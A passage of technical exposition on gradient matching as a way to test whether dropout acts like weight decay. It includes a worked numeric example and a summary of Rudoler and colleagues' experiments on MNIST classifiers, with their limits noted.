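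Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 1, and g is (−0.4, −0.2). The gradient of the squared-weight penalty is λ(4, 2), so λ = 0.1 cancels g exactly and the share of g's squared length removed is 100%. If g is (−0.4, 0.3) instead, the best λ is 0.05, which leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The squared length falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, a share of 20%, so the candidate is a poor description of the penalty.

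To check their method, Rudoler and colleagues trained ReLU networks with known penalties on the absolute and squared weights. The method recovered the penalties' strengths quite accurately, except when they were very weak or very strong.

They then applied it to 480 MNIST classifiers with three or five hidden layers, 128 to 512 units per layer, and dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. They fitted only one candidate, the squared-weight penalty. Its estimated strength rose steeply at high dropout rates in the narrower networks and was generally lower in wider ones. But the penalty accounted for only a small share of the gradient, so dropout had effects that weight decay doesn't describe.

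Rudoler and colleagues confirmed this by retraining ten networks with q = 0.3 from the same initial weights, replacing dropout with the estimated penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither.

The estimated penalties were tiny, with λ around one billionth, so it isn't surprising that they had no effect. All the retrained networks classified every training example correctly, which brings the loss gradient close to zero and leaves little to match. Rudoler and colleagues didn't try stronger weight decay in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how well a tuned penalty would have replaced dropout.

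The poor match is to be expected from the earlier formulas, which penalise the size of each unit's contribution to the output, not the size of its weights.

Gradient matching could also test the nonlinearity account. It can fit several candidate penalties at once, so one could include the squared identity gap alongside a penalty on slope or on the size of the units' contributions, and see which explains most of the gradient. The estimates would be unreliable if the candidates had similar gradients. For dropout, Rudoler and colleagues fitted no candidate involving nonlinearity, so their results neither support nor contradict that account.
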